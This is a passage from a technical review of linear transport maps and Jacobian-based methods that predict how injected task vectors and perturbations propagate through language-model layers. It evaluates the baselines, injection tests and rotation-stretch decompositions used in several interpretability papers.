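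This is good evidence that lengths scale proportionally up to the middle layers, but a linear map must also get the direction right. In a hypothetical example, a perturbation of size a produces the response (a cos a, a sin a). The response's length is always a, so the fitted exponent is exactly 1. But at a = 1, the response has turned by 57° from its direction for very small a, and the error of the linear estimate is 96% as long as the response itself. Curvature at right angles to the linear response is almost as hard to detect from lengths, since an even part 20% as long as the linear response adds only 2% to the total length. Computing the odd and even parts as vectors reveals both problems. In the hypothetical example, the even part at a = 1 is about 1.6 times as long as the odd part.

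Jaca and colleagues also let the perturbed models generate text, and the change in hidden states abruptly stopped being proportional to the perturbation. Two runs typically chose the same tokens for a while, with the perturbation detectable only in the hidden states. Once a token differed, the hidden states diverged quickly. The linear range of a transport map therefore applies only to a single pass over fixed text. Dufour and colleagues likewise warn that generation can amplify the errors in their linearised logits.

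### Skipping a layer at partial strength

Tao and colleagues studied a larger perturbation, which they made by skipping one layer so that the hidden state after it equalled the state before it. This perturbation is the layer's own addition to the hidden state with its sign reversed. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open model, the perturbation's size relative to the hidden state grew from 0.39 at training step 14,000 to 0.59 at step 143,000.

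To compare the two checkpoints at equal sizes, they scaled the perturbation at each token to a fraction of whichever checkpoint's natural size was smaller. They measured the output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical next-token distributions and at most 0.69. The divergence changed between the checkpoints as follows:

| Strength | Change over training (95% interval) |
|---|---|
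| 0.25 | +0.0013 (0.0009 to 0.0018) |
| 0.50 | +0.0001 (−0.0007 to 0.0009) |
| 0.75 | −0.0033 (−0.0053 to −0.0016) |
| 1.00 | −0.0086 (−0.0141 to −0.0046) |

Training made the later layers more sensitive to weak perturbations and less sensitive to strong ones. The table compares two checkpoints, not two perturbation sizes at one checkpoint, so it isn't a doubling test, but it still gives some evidence about the linear range. For small changes in the output, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so inside the linear range it should quadruple when the perturbation doubles. If that held for both checkpoints at all four strengths, the difference between their divergences would also quadruple with each doubling and could never change sign. The difference does change sign, so at least one checkpoint must depart from this scaling somewhere in the tested range.

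It does change sign, so at least one checkpoint departs from the quadratic rule at perturbations of up to about 40% of the hidden state's size. The departure may come from the divergence rather than the hidden states, since the divergence must flatten as it approaches its maximum. Recording the final hidden state at the four strengths for one checkpoint would distinguish between the two explanations.

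How much a perturbation shrank on its way to the output also depended on its direction. At the final checkpoint, the natural perturbation shrank slightly more than random perturbations of the same size, but slightly less than natural perturbations taken from other tokens. A size sweep should therefore include the directions the map is meant to cover.

### Whether fine-tuning stays in range

Many people who want to predict the effect of a weight change have a finished fine-tune, and cannot choose a conveniently small one. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (2026) writes the usual assumption as

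f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x; θ₀)ᵀτ

where f is the model's output, θ₀ the original weights and τ a weight task vector. The assumption is explicitly for a small τ, and a full fine-tune may not be small in this sense.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced the frequent success of adding weight task vectors to weight disentanglement, so that success does not by itself establish linearity. On inputs from one task, a disentangled model behaves as if only that task's vector had been added, and on inputs from none of the tasks it behaves like the original model. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a survey, they found that this property emerges from large-scale pre-training and is absent in a randomly initialised network.

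Linearity and disentanglement do not imply each other. In a perfectly linear model, a vector τ for task B changes the outputs on task A wherever J(x)ᵀτ is nonzero on task A's inputs. A very nonlinear model can be disentangled if each task vector leaves the outputs on other tasks unchanged. Good results from adding task vectors are therefore weak evidence about the range over which the model is linear.

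Methods for merging fine-tunes also become indistinguishable when the edits are small. Kunda and colleagues show that, to first order, a differentiable merging method simply adds the task vectors if its derivative with respect to each coefficient at zero is the original weight update. Tests at small coefficients therefore cannot determine which of these methods will best predict or combine full-strength edits.

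There are better reasons to think that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the linear range. The linearised fine-tuning of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues made task vectors combine better, but *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) reports that fully linearised fine-tunes lose several points of single-task accuracy on its six tasks. If ordinary fine-tuning had stayed within the linear range of the original model, we would expect linearisation to reduce accuracy very little. The inference is indirect, because the linearised model also follows a different path in training.

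Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko have a related result for LoRA adapters on two small GPT-2 models. If the curvature of the loss stayed constant during retraining by gradient descent, every step would be a combination of the starting gradient g, Hg, H²g and so on, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the start. The first four of these vectors captured only about 11% of the weight change over 50 retraining steps. Four directions may be too few for 50 steps even with constant curvature, so this is only weak evidence that the starting gradient and curvature stop describing the loss accurately during retraining.

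Other methods train an ordinary network to behave more linearly or to have less interference between tasks. *Watch Where You Linearize* lists penalties on Jacobian products (Yoshida and colleagues, 2025), a curvature-based method (Porrello and colleagues, 2026) and the distillation of linearised behaviour (Sommariva and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) encourages orthogonal weight updates during fine-tuning. This is meant to reduce interference, but an orthogonal update can still be far too large for a linear map. All these methods change the training, so they cannot widen the range that a linear map covers for an existing fine-tuned model.

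Restricting the edit to one layer removes the products between edits in different layers. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) linearises the network around a single merged layer. The approximation is exact for linear networks, and locally accurate for small enough updates in some piecewise-linear ones. In a piecewise-linear network, the range of accurate updates can end suddenly. For example, a ReLU with an input of 0.3 responds exactly linearly to input changes of ±0.2, so the even part of its response is zero. Input changes of ±0.5 change its output by +0.5 and −0.3, which makes the even part a quarter of the odd part. A sweep with widely spaced sizes can miss where the linear range ends. Most current language models have smooth gates, for which the error grows more gradually.

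For an existing fine-tune, the experimenter can scale the whole weight change by a factor s between −1 and 1 and run the same tests on the edited models. Recording the hidden state at layer l as well as the later state helps locate any nonlinearity. If the shift at layer l is proportional to s but the later change is not, the nonlinearity arises after layer l, where the transport map operates. If the shift at layer l fails the doubling test, the first-order pushforward is inaccurate, and the experimenter can replace it with the exact shift from a run of the edited model.

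When the full edit turns out to be too large for the tangent at h, averaging the Jacobian along the step still gives the exact response:

Δz = (average of J(h + tΔh) for t from 0 to 1) Δh

In the earlier toy example, the average slope between h = 2 and h = 3 is 1.5, which is exactly the change in z because h changes by 1. In a real model, a few forward-mode passes at points between h and h + Δh approximate the average response without forming any matrix. The result is valid only for that Δh on that prompt, so a different edit needs new passes.

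## Testing the map on new perturbations and in the running model

Even when the later state responds in exact proportion to a perturbation, the fitted matrix can be wrong, for instance because the fit used too few probes. To check the matrix, the experimenter compares its predictions with responses held out from the fit, and compares their accuracy with that of much simpler predictions. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

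| Test | What the experimenter compares | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out probes | Predicted and measured changes for new probes of the same kind | Identity map, constant mean response, map fitted to shuffled pairs |
| Held-out directions | The same, for vectors orthogonal to the task vector | Identity map |
| Held-out tasks | The same, for task vectors left out of the fit | Identity map, mean response to the other tasks' vectors |
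| Exact derivatives | AΔh and the average of JΔh over prompts | Identity map |
| Injection | The running model's behaviour with the original vector and with one read off the map | Random vectors of equal length, vectors from the identity map, a shuffled map and a gradient |

### Held-out probes and simple baselines

The usual score is the share of the squared response that the map explains:

1 − Σ‖Δz − AΔh‖² / Σ‖Δz‖²

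Perfect predictions score 100%, and predicting no change at all scores 0%. Anything worse than that is negative.

The identity map predicts Δz = Δh, because the residual stream carries an added vector forward unchanged. It requires no data, so if a fitted map cannot beat it, the experimenter has learned nothing about the later layers from the fit. The constant mean baseline predicts the average recorded change for every probe. For the shuffled baseline, the experimenter assigns each recorded response to a randomly chosen probe and repeats the whole fit. Any predictive accuracy this map has cannot come from the true pairing of probes with responses.

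In the earlier two-dimensional example, the true map had rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2), and the probes (2, 1) and (2, −1) were the task vector (2, 0) plus and minus some noise. With only two pairs, shuffling means swapping them. The shares of the squared response explained are:

| Prediction | New probe (1, 1) | Task vector (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 100% | 100% |
| Ridge fit, penalty towards the identity | 95% | 100% |
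| Ridge fit, penalty towards zero | 81% | 96% |
| Identity map | 80% | 100% |
| Constant mean response | 32% | 100% |
| Shuffled pairs | −172% | 100% |

All three baselines predict the response to the task vector perfectly. The ridge map with a penalty towards zero does slightly worse, even though its data were correctly paired. The identity succeeds because this map happens to leave (2, 0) unchanged. The constant and shuffled baselines succeed because the average probe is the task vector, so the average response is the response to the task vector. An accurate prediction for the task vector is therefore no evidence about the rest of the matrix.

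In the noise scheme of Yang and colleagues, the constant mean response explains about 80%, which matches the earlier estimate for the rank-one map. A map that explains 90% would therefore capture only half of the remaining 20%, which is the response to the noise. With isotropic noise and no task vector in the probes, the constant and shuffled baselines explain nothing, and the identity is the strongest baseline.

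### New directions and new tasks

A map fitted to few probes predicts poorly in new directions even if every measurement is exact. Suppose d = 4,096, the experimenter fits the map to 500 isotropic probes with a tiny penalty towards zero, and the later layers respond equally strongly in all directions. A new random vector lies mostly outside the span of the probes, so the map explains only 500/4,096, or 12%, of the squared response. If the later layers add an orthogonal component of equal length to the vector, the identity map explains 50%. Replacing the penalty towards zero with one towards the identity would raise the fitted map's share to 56%.

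To test on a new task, the experimenter fits the map to noise around the task vectors of, say, six tasks, predicts the response to a seventh task's vector, and compares the predicted hidden states with the measured ones. Accuracy on the seventh task is a less suitable measure because it also depends on how good the task vector is. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, built a set of 3,096 few-shot tasks and tested task vectors on them in Llama-3-8B. The vectors' effectiveness varied a lot with the type of task, and complex tasks relied on several vectors for separate subtasks. A single vector may therefore fail on such a task even if the map predicts its effect correctly. This variation is also a reason to hold out tasks of different types, since success on another one-word classification task would be weak evidence of success on a complex one.

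### Whole states and single directions

The share of the squared response sums over all d coordinates, so a map can do badly on it while being accurate in the few directions somebody cares about. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found an example. They averaged Jacobians over a thousand prompts for Qwen3.6-27B, a standard 64-layer model, and for two models that run the same layers repeatedly. They then multiplied hidden states by these averaged matrices and compared the results with the real later states.

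Across 39 layers in Qwen, the result had a cosine of only 0.19 with the real state, and its top token matched the model's own output 2% of the time. Yet the same matrix still carried a specific concept. For a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the top word was "Italy", which is not in the prompt.

The reverse happened in Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. A matrix from the second pass to the third gave cosines of 0.31 to 0.45, better than Qwen's, but the mapping lost "Italy", although both the starting and the target state demonstrably contained it. To decide whether a matrix is usable at long range, Wang and Reid therefore check whether it moves a test word far up the ranking and whether adding the corresponding direction changes the model's behaviour, rather than using whole-state measures.

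These tests used whole states rather than perturbations, and "Italy" is one concept, but the lesson also applies to transport maps. Total error and error in specific logits are not interchangeable. An experimenter needs the total error to predict the full change in the later state, but should measure the error in specific logits directly if the goal is to predict only those.

### Agreement with exact derivatives

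Differentiation gives the experimenter a check that does not depend on the injections used for the fit. It also shows where an error comes from. For a held-out vector on a held-out prompt,

Δz − AΔh = [Δz − J(x)Δh] + [J(x)Δh − J̄Δh] + [J̄Δh − AΔh]

The first bracket is the curvature on that prompt, the second is the difference between that prompt's linear response and the average over prompts, and the third is the error of the fit. One forward-mode pass on the prompt gives J(x)Δh, and averaging the results over many prompts gives J̄Δh.

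Suppose the state is a single number, with Δh = 1 and a measured response of 1.5. If the slope is 1.4 on this prompt, 1.25 on average and 1.1 in the fitted map, the total error of 0.4 splits into 0.1 (1.5 − 1.4), 0.15 (1.4 − 1.25) and 0.15 (1.25 − 1.1). More probes can remove only the third part. These parts are not fully separate if the map was fitted to long probes. Such a map estimates the slope over the whole step rather than at its start, so the third part includes some error from curvature. A second fit with much shorter probes would show how much.

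The derivative code needs a separate check. *JLence*, a reproduction of the Jacobian lens on a Mac for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, compares its derivatives with the effects of small finite changes and finds agreement to about 1–2%. A check like this would easily catch an error like the one in the earlier toy example, where wrongly treating a quantity as constant gave a slope of 1.2 instead of 1.4, an error of 14%.

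*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a version of the test that needs only one logit. It runs the model on a clean text and backpropagates from the target token's logit to the hidden state at one position. It then runs a corrupted version of the text and takes the difference between the two hidden states at that position as Δh. The gradient times Δh predicts the change in the logit. To measure the actual change, it replaces only that position's hidden state in the clean run with the one from the corrupted run and reads the logit again. It repeats this at every layer and for corruption rates from 10% to 90%.

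An experimenter can add a transport map to this comparison with almost no extra computation by multiplying the token's unembedding row by AΔh (allowing for the final normalisation). The displacements come from real changes to the text, so they cover directions that Gaussian noise hardly samples.

### Injecting a vector read off the map

Yang and colleagues tested their map by turning it around. Write u₊ and u₋ for the unembedding rows of "positive" and "negative". On the linear account, adding Δh at layer l raises the sum of the two logits by

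(u₊ + u₋) · AΔh

The vector of a given length that raises this sum most points along Aᵀ(u₊ + u₋), the sum of the two mapped unembedding rows. Yang and colleagues rescaled this vector to the length of the trained task vector τ, injected it at the last token of layer l in place of τ, and measured accuracy on SST-2.

The vector is the same for every review and favours both labels, so it carries no information about which label is correct. It raises the scores of the two labels above those of all other words in the vocabulary, and the model's processing of the review determines which label scores higher.

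In Llama-3.1-8B, the reconstructed vector matched the accuracy of the trained one at most layers. The same held for seven other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. This is a more demanding test than regression error because the vector has to work in the running model, with all its nonlinear parts. If the fitted rows had been pure noise, the reconstruction would have been a random vector, which is unlikely to have matched the trained one at so many layers.

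In the same paper, Yang and colleagues also tested a linear map that needs no fitting. Each attention head multiplies the states it attends to by two weight matrices in turn. They applied the product of these matrices to τ for every later head, added up the results, rescaled the sum to the length of τ and injected it at the original layer. The map leaves out the attention weights, the normalisation and the MLPs. The injected vector restored much of the accuracy gain in Llama-3.1-8B and also worked in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, but not in Llama-3-70B or either Llama 2 model. The reconstruction from the fitted map worked in all eight models, so fitting seems to capture something the attention matrices alone miss.

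### How a poor map could pass the injection test

The biggest worry is that the reconstructed vector may resemble τ. We already know τ works, so a close copy would pass the test regardless of how good the map was. The extreme case is a rank-one map, whose reconstruction is τ or −τ. Adding noise to the probes prevents that exact outcome, but several common weaknesses in the fit still bias the reconstruction towards τ.

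Suppose the true best direction has a cosine of 0.2 with τ, d is 4,096 and there is no measurement error. These figures are calculated for the noise scheme and are not results from the paper:

| Fit | Cosine between reconstruction and τ |
|---|---|
| Exact map | 0.20 |
| Ample probes, but a penalty that halves the response across τ | 0.38 |
| 500 probes, negligible penalty | 0.50 |
| Rank-one map | 1.00 |

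The last three fits in the table recover the response along τ very accurately but underestimate the response in other directions, so τ gets too much weight in the reconstruction. Stopping the optimiser early can have the same effect. Fitting the map to shuffled pairs would too, because shuffling destroys the response to the noise but keeps the average response to τ, and a map fitted this way might well pass the injection test.

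The cosine between the two vectors should therefore accompany the accuracies. In describing the test, Yang and colleagues report neither this cosine nor a random or shuffled control. Two further controls would be informative. One is to remove the component along τ from the reconstructed vector, rescale the remainder and inject it. The other is to inject a vector with the same cosine to τ as the reconstruction but a random remainder. If this second vector reaches the same accuracy as the reconstruction, the map's estimates in directions other than τ contributed nothing.

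A random vector of equal length is a necessary control because it shows whether any disturbance of that size would help, but it is easy to beat because it is nearly orthogonal to any useful direction. The identity map, which injects u₊ + u₋ rescaled but otherwise unchanged, is a harder control. It may well succeed at late layers, since trained vectors there already favour words related to the task, so the fitted map needs to outperform it at early layers.

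Accuracy can also miss large errors in the size of the predicted effect. If the strongest competing word leads both labels by 3 logits, a vector that raises both labels by 4 logits gives the same answers as one that raises them by 12. The predicted effect could therefore be wrong by a factor of three without changing accuracy. Comparing the predicted and measured logits would reveal this error and needs no extra runs.

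The test is also narrow, because a single combination of the map's 4,096 rows determines the reconstructed vector and all the results are for one dataset. Other predictions from the same map would be easy to check. For example, the direction Aᵀ(u₊ − u₋) should push the model towards "positive" on every review, by an amount the experimenter can calculate beforehand. The labels of the question-classification dataset TREC would provide six more directions, on prompts that end differently.

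And none of this strictly requires a fitted matrix, since backward passes from u₊ + u₋ give the corresponding direction of the average Jacobian. Wang and Reid inject directions of just this kind for individual words:

h ← h + αd, with d = J̄ᵀu / ‖J̄ᵀu‖

They report that such injections change the models' outputs in the predicted, concept-specific ways. The gradient vector is therefore the most important baseline for Yang and colleagues' reconstruction. A fitted map would be worth fitting if its vector worked better than the gradient vector at full length, where the derivative at zero may no longer describe the response.

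A failed injection isn't conclusive either, because the same kind of direction can pass one intervention test and fail another in the same model. Wang and Reid found this in Huginn, the other looped model they studied. After an intervention rerouted concepts that Huginn had computed itself, it could put them into words in 98% of cases. In 97 attempts, it never put a concept injected from outside into words, although Ouro could.

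### Decoding states through the whole-state map

Yang and colleagues tested their second matrix, the one for whole states, by using it to decode answers on new prompts. At intermediate layers, this was substantially more accurate than applying the unembedding matrix directly. They take this as a sign that the hidden-state updates are strongly linear.

Direct decoding, or the logit lens, uses the identity as its map. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this method assumes a concept already lies along its output direction at the layer being decoded. According to earlier work the paper cites, this assumption makes the method unreliable in early layers, and it fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. Almost any sensible matrix should do better in these cases.

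A fairer baseline would be a matrix fitted to unperturbed states and then applied to perturbed ones. If it decoded the answers equally well, the perturbations would have added nothing to the fit. This is quite possible, because hidden states vary much more between prompts than under an injection. The whole-state matrix has also passed only a decoding test, and a method that decodes well may not be useful for interventions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens and the tuned lens as mainly decoding tools, with little use for interventions, and the Jacobian lens as useful for both.

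### The correlation across layers

The map also predicts how well its own reconstruction should work. For each layer, Yang and colleagues computed

‖U_T A(τ − τ̂)‖ / ‖U_T Aτ‖

where τ̂ is the reconstructed vector and U_T contains only the unembedding rows of the labels. This is the predicted gap between the label logits under the two vectors, relative to the predicted effect of τ. Their Theorem 1 bounds the true gap by this kind of estimate plus a term for the error of the fit. They therefore expected lower accuracy at layers with a larger gap.

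Over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the gap and the accuracy of the reconstructed vector was −0.49 (p = 0.0042). The correlation has the sign that Yang and colleagues predicted, and they call it compelling evidence for their theory, but the gap accounts for only 24% of the variance in accuracy.

The p-value also treats the layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers of one model are surely similar. If the 32 layers amounted to only 16 independent observations, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.05. The accuracy of trained vectors also tends to fall towards the later layers, so anything else that changes with depth would correlate with accuracy too. A better test would correlate the gap with the accuracy lost relative to τ at the same layer, in all eight models.

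The direction of the gap also matters. By construction, the map predicts that τ̂ raises the sum of the label logits at least as much as τ does. If it predicts that τ raises each label's logit by 2 and τ̂ raises each by 5, the relative gap is 1.5, which counts as a bad reconstruction even though the predicted effect is stronger. A large gap could still hurt accuracy, for example if τ̂ favours one label over the other or if a noisy fit exaggerates its effect. Reporting the sum and the difference of the two logits separately would help to tell these cases apart.

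### Tests that start from a weight change

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the average hidden-state shift from one gradient step with a steering vector built from 80 labelled pairs. The cosine between them rose through the middle layers to a peak of about 0.58 at layers 19 and 20. Two random vectors in the model's 896 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03. A more informative baseline would be the shift from a gradient step on an unrelated task, because hidden-state changes tend to share some common directions.

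They then injected the shift into the original model, which improved held-out accuracy on BoolQ by up to 10 points. The shift's effect at different strengths closely followed that of the labelled steering vector. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.58 can evidently have almost the same effect on accuracy. This strengthens the doubt about Yang and colleagues' injection test, because a reconstruction that only moderately resembles τ might also match its effect.

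The vectors matched at a learning rate of 0.0001, but the match collapsed at 0.001. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko do not say explicitly whether they measured the shifts by running the edited model or computed them by differentiation, but the collapse implies that they measured them. A derivative is linear in the weight change, so a step ten times as large would make the vector ten times as long without changing its direction, and the cosine would stay the same. The result therefore also fits their size sweep, in which the linear part of the loss dominated near 0.0001.

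For their other steering experiment, they replaced the gradient step with random weight changes. They drew many changes, kept those that most improved a task, and averaged the hidden-state shifts that these caused. The result served as a steering vector. They chose its layer and strength on one set of examples, built it on a second and reported accuracy on a third. The control was a random vector of the same length at the same layer. They ran this in 14 settings, each a combination of model and task. Five of them, with changes in accuracy in percentage points:

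| Model and task | Best weight change | Steering vector | Random vector | Steering vector, other tasks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, BoolQ | +4.7 | +10.7 | +5.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, HellaSwag | +2.3 | +2.7 | −6.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BoolQ (one of two runs) | 0.0 | +5.5 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | +1.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| OLMo-7B, BoolQ | +2.1 | +1.2 | −3.9 | −17.0 |

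Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko write that the steering vector beat the random control in 9 of the 14 settings. In their full results, it is ahead in all 14, and by more than two points in nine. Their count may therefore use a threshold of about two points, though they state none. On BoolQ, the steering vector gained 10.7 points and the random vector gained 5.7, so without the control, more than half of the steering vector's gain would look like an effect of the chosen direction. The steering vector can also hurt performance on other tasks, as on OLMo-7B, where it gained 1.2 points on BoolQ but lost an average of 17 on the rest.

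In 11 of the 14 settings, the steering vector gained more than the best weight change. In six of those, the best weight change gained nothing on the final examples, but the vector still helped. The vector averages several weight changes and has a tuned strength, so it could outperform any single one. But the gains are poor evidence that the vector reproduces what the weight changes do, because a faithful reproduction should have gained about as much as they did.

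Agreement is closer in the small four-layer transformer, where Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the shifts from weight changes along the retraining path with the shift from full retraining. The cosines were between 0.94 and 0.99 from the embedding to the last layer, and 0.88 after the final normalisation. Other weight changes gave much lower cosines.

None of these experiments fits a transport map. They compare hidden-state shifts with each other or with behaviour, but never predict a later hidden state from an earlier one. A direct test on the weight side would combine the two lines of work. The experimenter would fit A to injected noise in the original model, then take a fine-tune whose edits all lie at or before layer l and record the shift Δh it causes at the last token. The prediction, AΔh, could then be compared with the response to injecting Δh into the original model, which is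 what the map is supposed to predict, and with the response from running the fine-tuned model, which is what people care about.

The two responses will usually differ, because the fine-tune also changes the other tokens. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* points out that, for the same reason, even completely replacing the last token's state may not recover the other run's answer. Recording both responses lets the experimenter separate the map's error from the effect of the other tokens, which no single-token map can predict.

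## Reading the fitted map as rotation and stretch

Even an accurate transport map has too many entries to interpret by inspection. Yang and colleagues summarise theirs with the polar decomposition, which splits a square matrix into a stretch and a rotation. They conclude that later layers rotate an early task vector towards the words it has to favour, and mostly lengthen a late one. Their evidence is fairly good for early vectors turning towards these words, but much weaker for the layers acting as a rotation in general.

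### Splitting a matrix into a stretch and a rotation

The polar decomposition writes the fitted matrix A as

A = QS

The symmetric matrix S stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, by factors equal to the singular values of A. Q then rotates the result, possibly with a reflection, without changing lengths or angles. Since AᵀA = S², S is the square root of AᵀA. If S is invertible, Q = AS⁻¹.

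Suppose an invented map A has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5). Then AᵀA has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4.25), and its square root S, the stretch, has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.9). The rotation Q = AS⁻¹ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so it turns vectors clockwise by about 53°.

S turns the vector (1, 0) 53° anticlockwise, to (0.6, 0.8), and Q turns it back to (1, 0). The whole map therefore leaves this vector unchanged, although Q is a 53° rotation. A stretch turns every vector that doesn't lie along one of its axes, so the angle by which Q turns a vector can be very different from the angle by which the whole map turns it.

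### Early and late task vectors

For each layer, Yang and colleagues multiplied the trained task vector τ by the rotation Q alone and measured task alignment, the average cosine between the result and the unembedding rows of "positive" and "negative". In Llama-3.1-8B, the rotation raised task alignment substantially, especially for early layers. After the rotation, early-layer vectors that had decoded to apparently random tokens decoded to words related to the task. The cosine between τ and Qτ rose with depth, which they interpret as a shift from rotation to stretch.

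Measurements in the running model, which don't depend on the fitted matrix, agree with part of this account. After an injection at layer 8 of 32, the alignment of the hidden states with the labels began to change only several layers later. After an injection at layer 24, it changed immediately. Yang and colleagues varied the injection layer in steps of two and located the switch between the two patterns at layers 18 to 20. At about the same depth, hidden states from prompts with worked examples begin to align more closely with the labels than those from prompts without them.

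The gain in alignment and the rising cosine also appear in the other seven models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-70B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B. The tokens decoded after rotation are for Llama-3.1-8B only.

The contrast between early and late vectors before rotation also has exceptions. In Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, the late vectors decode to unrelated tokens too, many of them Chinese. These vectors may still change considerably before they reach the output, or they may promote the labels too weakly to bring them into the top ten. In Llama-2-13B, the early vector's top ten tokens already include both "negative" and "positive".

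Alignment with both labels also doesn't help the model choose between them. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) separates what the labels' unembedding rows share, which identifies the task, from the contrast between the correct label and the others. The average cosine with "positive" and "negative" mainly captures the shared part.

### The role of attention heads

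An attention head's OV circuit is the product of its output and value matrices. If a head gives the last token an attention weight of c, injecting τ at that token adds roughly c times the OV circuit's output for τ to the residual stream, ignoring normalisation. Yang and colleagues argue that these additions turn the vector. For example, if the heads add a vector that is as long as τ and perpendicular to it, the sum points 45° away from τ and is 1.41 times as long.

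In the test described earlier, injecting the summed OV outputs in place of τ recovered much of the accuracy gain in five of the eight models. Adding each layer's share of the sum at that layer is closer to what the model does, but it gave lower accuracy. The paper attributes this to the different scales of hidden states across layers, which make it hard to size the added vectors correctly. The more successful version injects the whole sum early, and the later layers then process it again, so its success is better evidence that the sum is a useful task vector than that τ acts through exactly this route.

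The same test with MLPs recovered far less, and adding the MLP outputs to the OV sum didn't help. But Yang and colleagues passed the task vector τ through each MLP without first adding it to the hidden state, as would normally happen. Suppose an MLP squared its input, the hidden state were 3 and τ were 1. Adding τ would raise the output from 9 to 16, a difference of 7, but passing τ through alone would give 1. The test could therefore miss most of what the MLPs contribute.

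Removing heads gave more consistent results. Yang and colleagues scored each head after the injection by multiplying the size of its output by the size of the gradient of the correct label's probability with respect to that output. In all eight models, setting the outputs of the top-scoring 10% of heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%.

The top-scoring heads were most common just after the injection layer, and in five models their share rose again near the final layer. They attended more to the last few tokens, where the vector was, while random heads attended mostly to the first token. However, setting a head's output to zero also removes its contribution to reading the review. A more specific test would replace the output with the one from a run without the vector, which removes only the head's response to the injection.

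*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of vectors that steer refusals, also points to OV circuits, since holding the attention patterns fixed reduced performance by only about 9%.

### Related evidence from other injected vectors

Attention heads may matter less for other kinds of behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report when someone had injected a concept vector. In Gemma 2 9B, removing attention heads barely changed how often the model detected the injection.

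Fonseca Rivera and Africa also fitted a map from the vector v injected at layer 28 to the change it caused at layer 41. The map has the form Av + b, where b is a constant vector. They fitted it on 140 concepts and tested it on 28 others. The predicted and measured changes had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.44 for a prediction that only rescales v. They take this difference as confirmation that the layers rotate the vector.

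A fairer baseline would be the constant b alone. By layer 41, the average change over the training concepts had a cosine of about 0.75 with the changes for 18 held-out concepts. Always predicting that average would give the same cosine without the matrix, so the matrix may account for much less of the 0.85 than the comparison with rescaling suggests. The injection test also lacks this baseline. Injecting the predicted change at layer 41 gave a detection probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from a normal injection at layer 28, while the raw concept vector gave 0.326. Injecting b alone would show whether the concept-specific part of the prediction matters.

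A rotation also preserves the angles between vectors, so no single rotation can align vectors that point in different directions. In this experiment, "rotation" can only mean that each vector turns.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) provides some evidence that angles are preserved. It extracted steering directions separately at each layer of four models. The cosine between two versions of the same direction was about 0.5 at two layers apart and close to the level for random vectors at eight. One type of direction, for a risk-taking persona, kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 even at 14 to 16 layers apart. The relationships between different directions at the same layer changed less from layer to layer, as they would if a common rotation turned all the directions. But because the directions were extracted separately at each layer, they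 don't establish that the layers transform one version of a direction into the next.

### What the fit leaves undetermined

The rotation is unique only if A is invertible. For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), the stretch sets the second coordinate to zero, so Q can keep that coordinate or flip its sign without changing A.

This is a practical problem because Yang and colleagues had far fewer probes than dimensions. They fitted the maps on at most 1,000 prompts, so with one probe per prompt, at least 3,096 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B went untested. In those dimensions:

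- a closed-form ridge fit with a penalty towards zero predicts no response, so Q is arbitrary;
- a fit by gradient descent from a random matrix keeps much of that random matrix, so Q is unique but largely reflects the starting values;
- a fit with a penalty towards the identity predicts that vectors pass through unchanged, so Q tends towards the identity.

The three fits could predict the recorded responses equally well and still give very different rotations.

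More probes would not entirely solve the problem, because Q gives weak directions the same weight as strong ones. Suppose the true map has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01), and measurement noise turns the last entry into −0.01. The predictions hardly change, but Q changes from the identity to a reflection. In a real model, many of the 4,096 singular values may be small enough for noise to have this effect.

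### Which claims survive

The fit determines Aτ well, and much better than it determines A's effect on an arbitrary vector, because every probe contains the task vector τ. The noise largely cancels in the average of 1,000 probes, which differs from τ by only about 1.6% of τ's length, so Aτ is close to the average recorded response. If this response points towards the labels and τ doesn't, the later layers have turned τ towards the labels, and the experimenter can establish this without fitting a matrix.

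Qτ is less certain, because it also depends on how the fitted map treats other vectors. Suppose the later layers carry τ forward and add a perpendicular component of equal length, so that the response points 45° away from τ. Let c be the factor by which the fitted map multiplies a vector in that perpendicular direction. The angle between τ and Qτ then has a tangent of 1/(1 + c):

| Fitted response in the perpendicular direction | Angle between τ and Qτ |
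|---|---|
| Carried forward unchanged (c = 1) | 27° |
| Half of that (c = 0.5) | 34° |
| None (c = 0) | 45° |

The true response to τ is the same in all three rows. In the last row, Qτ points in exactly the same direction as Aτ. Penalizing the map towards zero or using too few probes pushes the fit towards that case, so even a poor map can give a Qτ that aligns well with the labels. We should also expect some alignment because τ was trained to raise the probability of the correct label.

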